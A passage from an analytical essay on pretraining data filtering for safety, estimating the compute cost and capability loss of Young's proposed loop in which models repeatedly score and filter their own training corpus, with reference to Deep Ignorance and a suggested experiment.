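Extended further, this formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. The projection by Mohri and colleagues is about 25,000 times higher. The two are not directly comparable, because the 2025 study started from a corpus that others had already cleaned and enriched with synthetic text. The direction of the trend is better established than any particular threshold. The 2025 study's researchers warn that a different curve might fit better as F approaches 100%, and they found a much slower shift when they held model size fixed.

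A developer who measures how much a safety filter reduces capability in small models may therefore underestimate the loss in a large one. The better response to this trend is to keep the safety threshold and relax the *quality* filter. A looser filter is the usual response, but loosening the safety filter would let harmful text back in. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend reserving quality filtering for noisy datasets when text is scarce. They also found that computer code could make up as much as half of the training data without reducing performance on language tasks.

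*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that filtering whole documents instead of tokens removes more harmless text, and that this loss also matters more when data are limited.

### The computation that rounds require

Repeated filtering also uses computing power that could have gone into a better model. Training is usually estimated to take 6ND operations and scoring 2ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A round that trains a model and has it score its own corpus therefore takes as much compute as one and a third training runs, and five rounds take as much as 6.7. Young's algorithm then trains the model it returns on the final corpus, which brings the total to 7.7 runs. These figures ignore the small saving as the corpus shrinks.

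With a fixed budget, only 13% of the available computation would go to training the final model. That could easily reduce the model's abilities more than deleting the documents would. K does not measure this loss.

The true ratio depends on how developers train and score. *Deep Ignorance* measured about 8.3ND operations for training, because its training run repeated some calculations to save memory. Scoring would then add only 24% to each round. Scoring could also take much more than 2ND operations, since the model has to read the constitution as well as the document. If it reprocessed a 2,000-token constitution with every 1,000-token document, scoring would take as much computation as training. Storing the model's intermediate results for the constitution would avoid most of this extra computation.

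A small classifier takes far less compute. The compute it needs to score the data, as a share of one training run, is its parameter count divided by three times that of the model being trained. A 224-million-parameter classifier, the size of the stronger one in Rathi and Radford's test of weak labels, would add about 4% to the compute used to train their 1.8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.02% for a model with 405 billion parameters.

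In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. About 70% of the filtering computation went into preparing labels and training the classifier. Scanning the corpus took the rest, about 0.25% of the training computation. Retraining the classifier on the same labels and rescanning the corpus four more times would have raised the total to about 1.9%. But this would not test Young's idea that a model trained on cleaner text becomes a better filter, because the language model would not be retrained.

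Small language models could preserve that part of the loop. Suppose a developer plans to train a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. In each of five rounds, it trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a random 160 billion tokens of the current corpus, then uses that model to score the whole corpus. The five rounds would add about 3.4% to the compute needed for the final training run, nearly all of it for scoring. This seems the most practical way to run the loop for a leading model, if small models can judge the difficult documents.

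### Young's proposed experiment

Young suggests testing the loop on a medium-sized model over five to ten rounds and calls this "cheap relative to typical pretraining research". The *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, each took about 3.1 × 10²² operations to train. At that scale, five rounds and a final model would take about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, and ten rounds about 4.2 × 10²³, or roughly 1% of the compute Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

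Young's estimate is therefore reasonable for a major developer and feasible for some others. The models released with *Deep Ignorance* include results from four separate pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens each. A five-round test would need six runs, and the first would also supply the unfiltered model for comparison. Controls, such as a single stricter pass that removes the same amount of text, would require more runs.

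The researchers could keep the amount of training text constant by starting with a larger corpus. If each round removed 3% of the remaining text, they would need to start with 582 billion tokens to have 500 billion left after five rounds. Each model would train on a random 500 billion tokens of the current corpus and then score the whole corpus. Repeating the experiment with no spare text would probably add little, because by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, removing 14% of a corpus reduces its effective data by less than 0.1%.

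The harder problem is whether a medium-sized model can act as the judge. Even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right, and it had no training in following instructions. With that training, it might still be unable to tell dangerous virology from ordinary virology. If the loop stalled at this size, researchers would not know whether the filtered training text was the cause or the model was too weak to filter in the first place. They could check by having each round's model and a much stronger one score the same expert-labelled documents.
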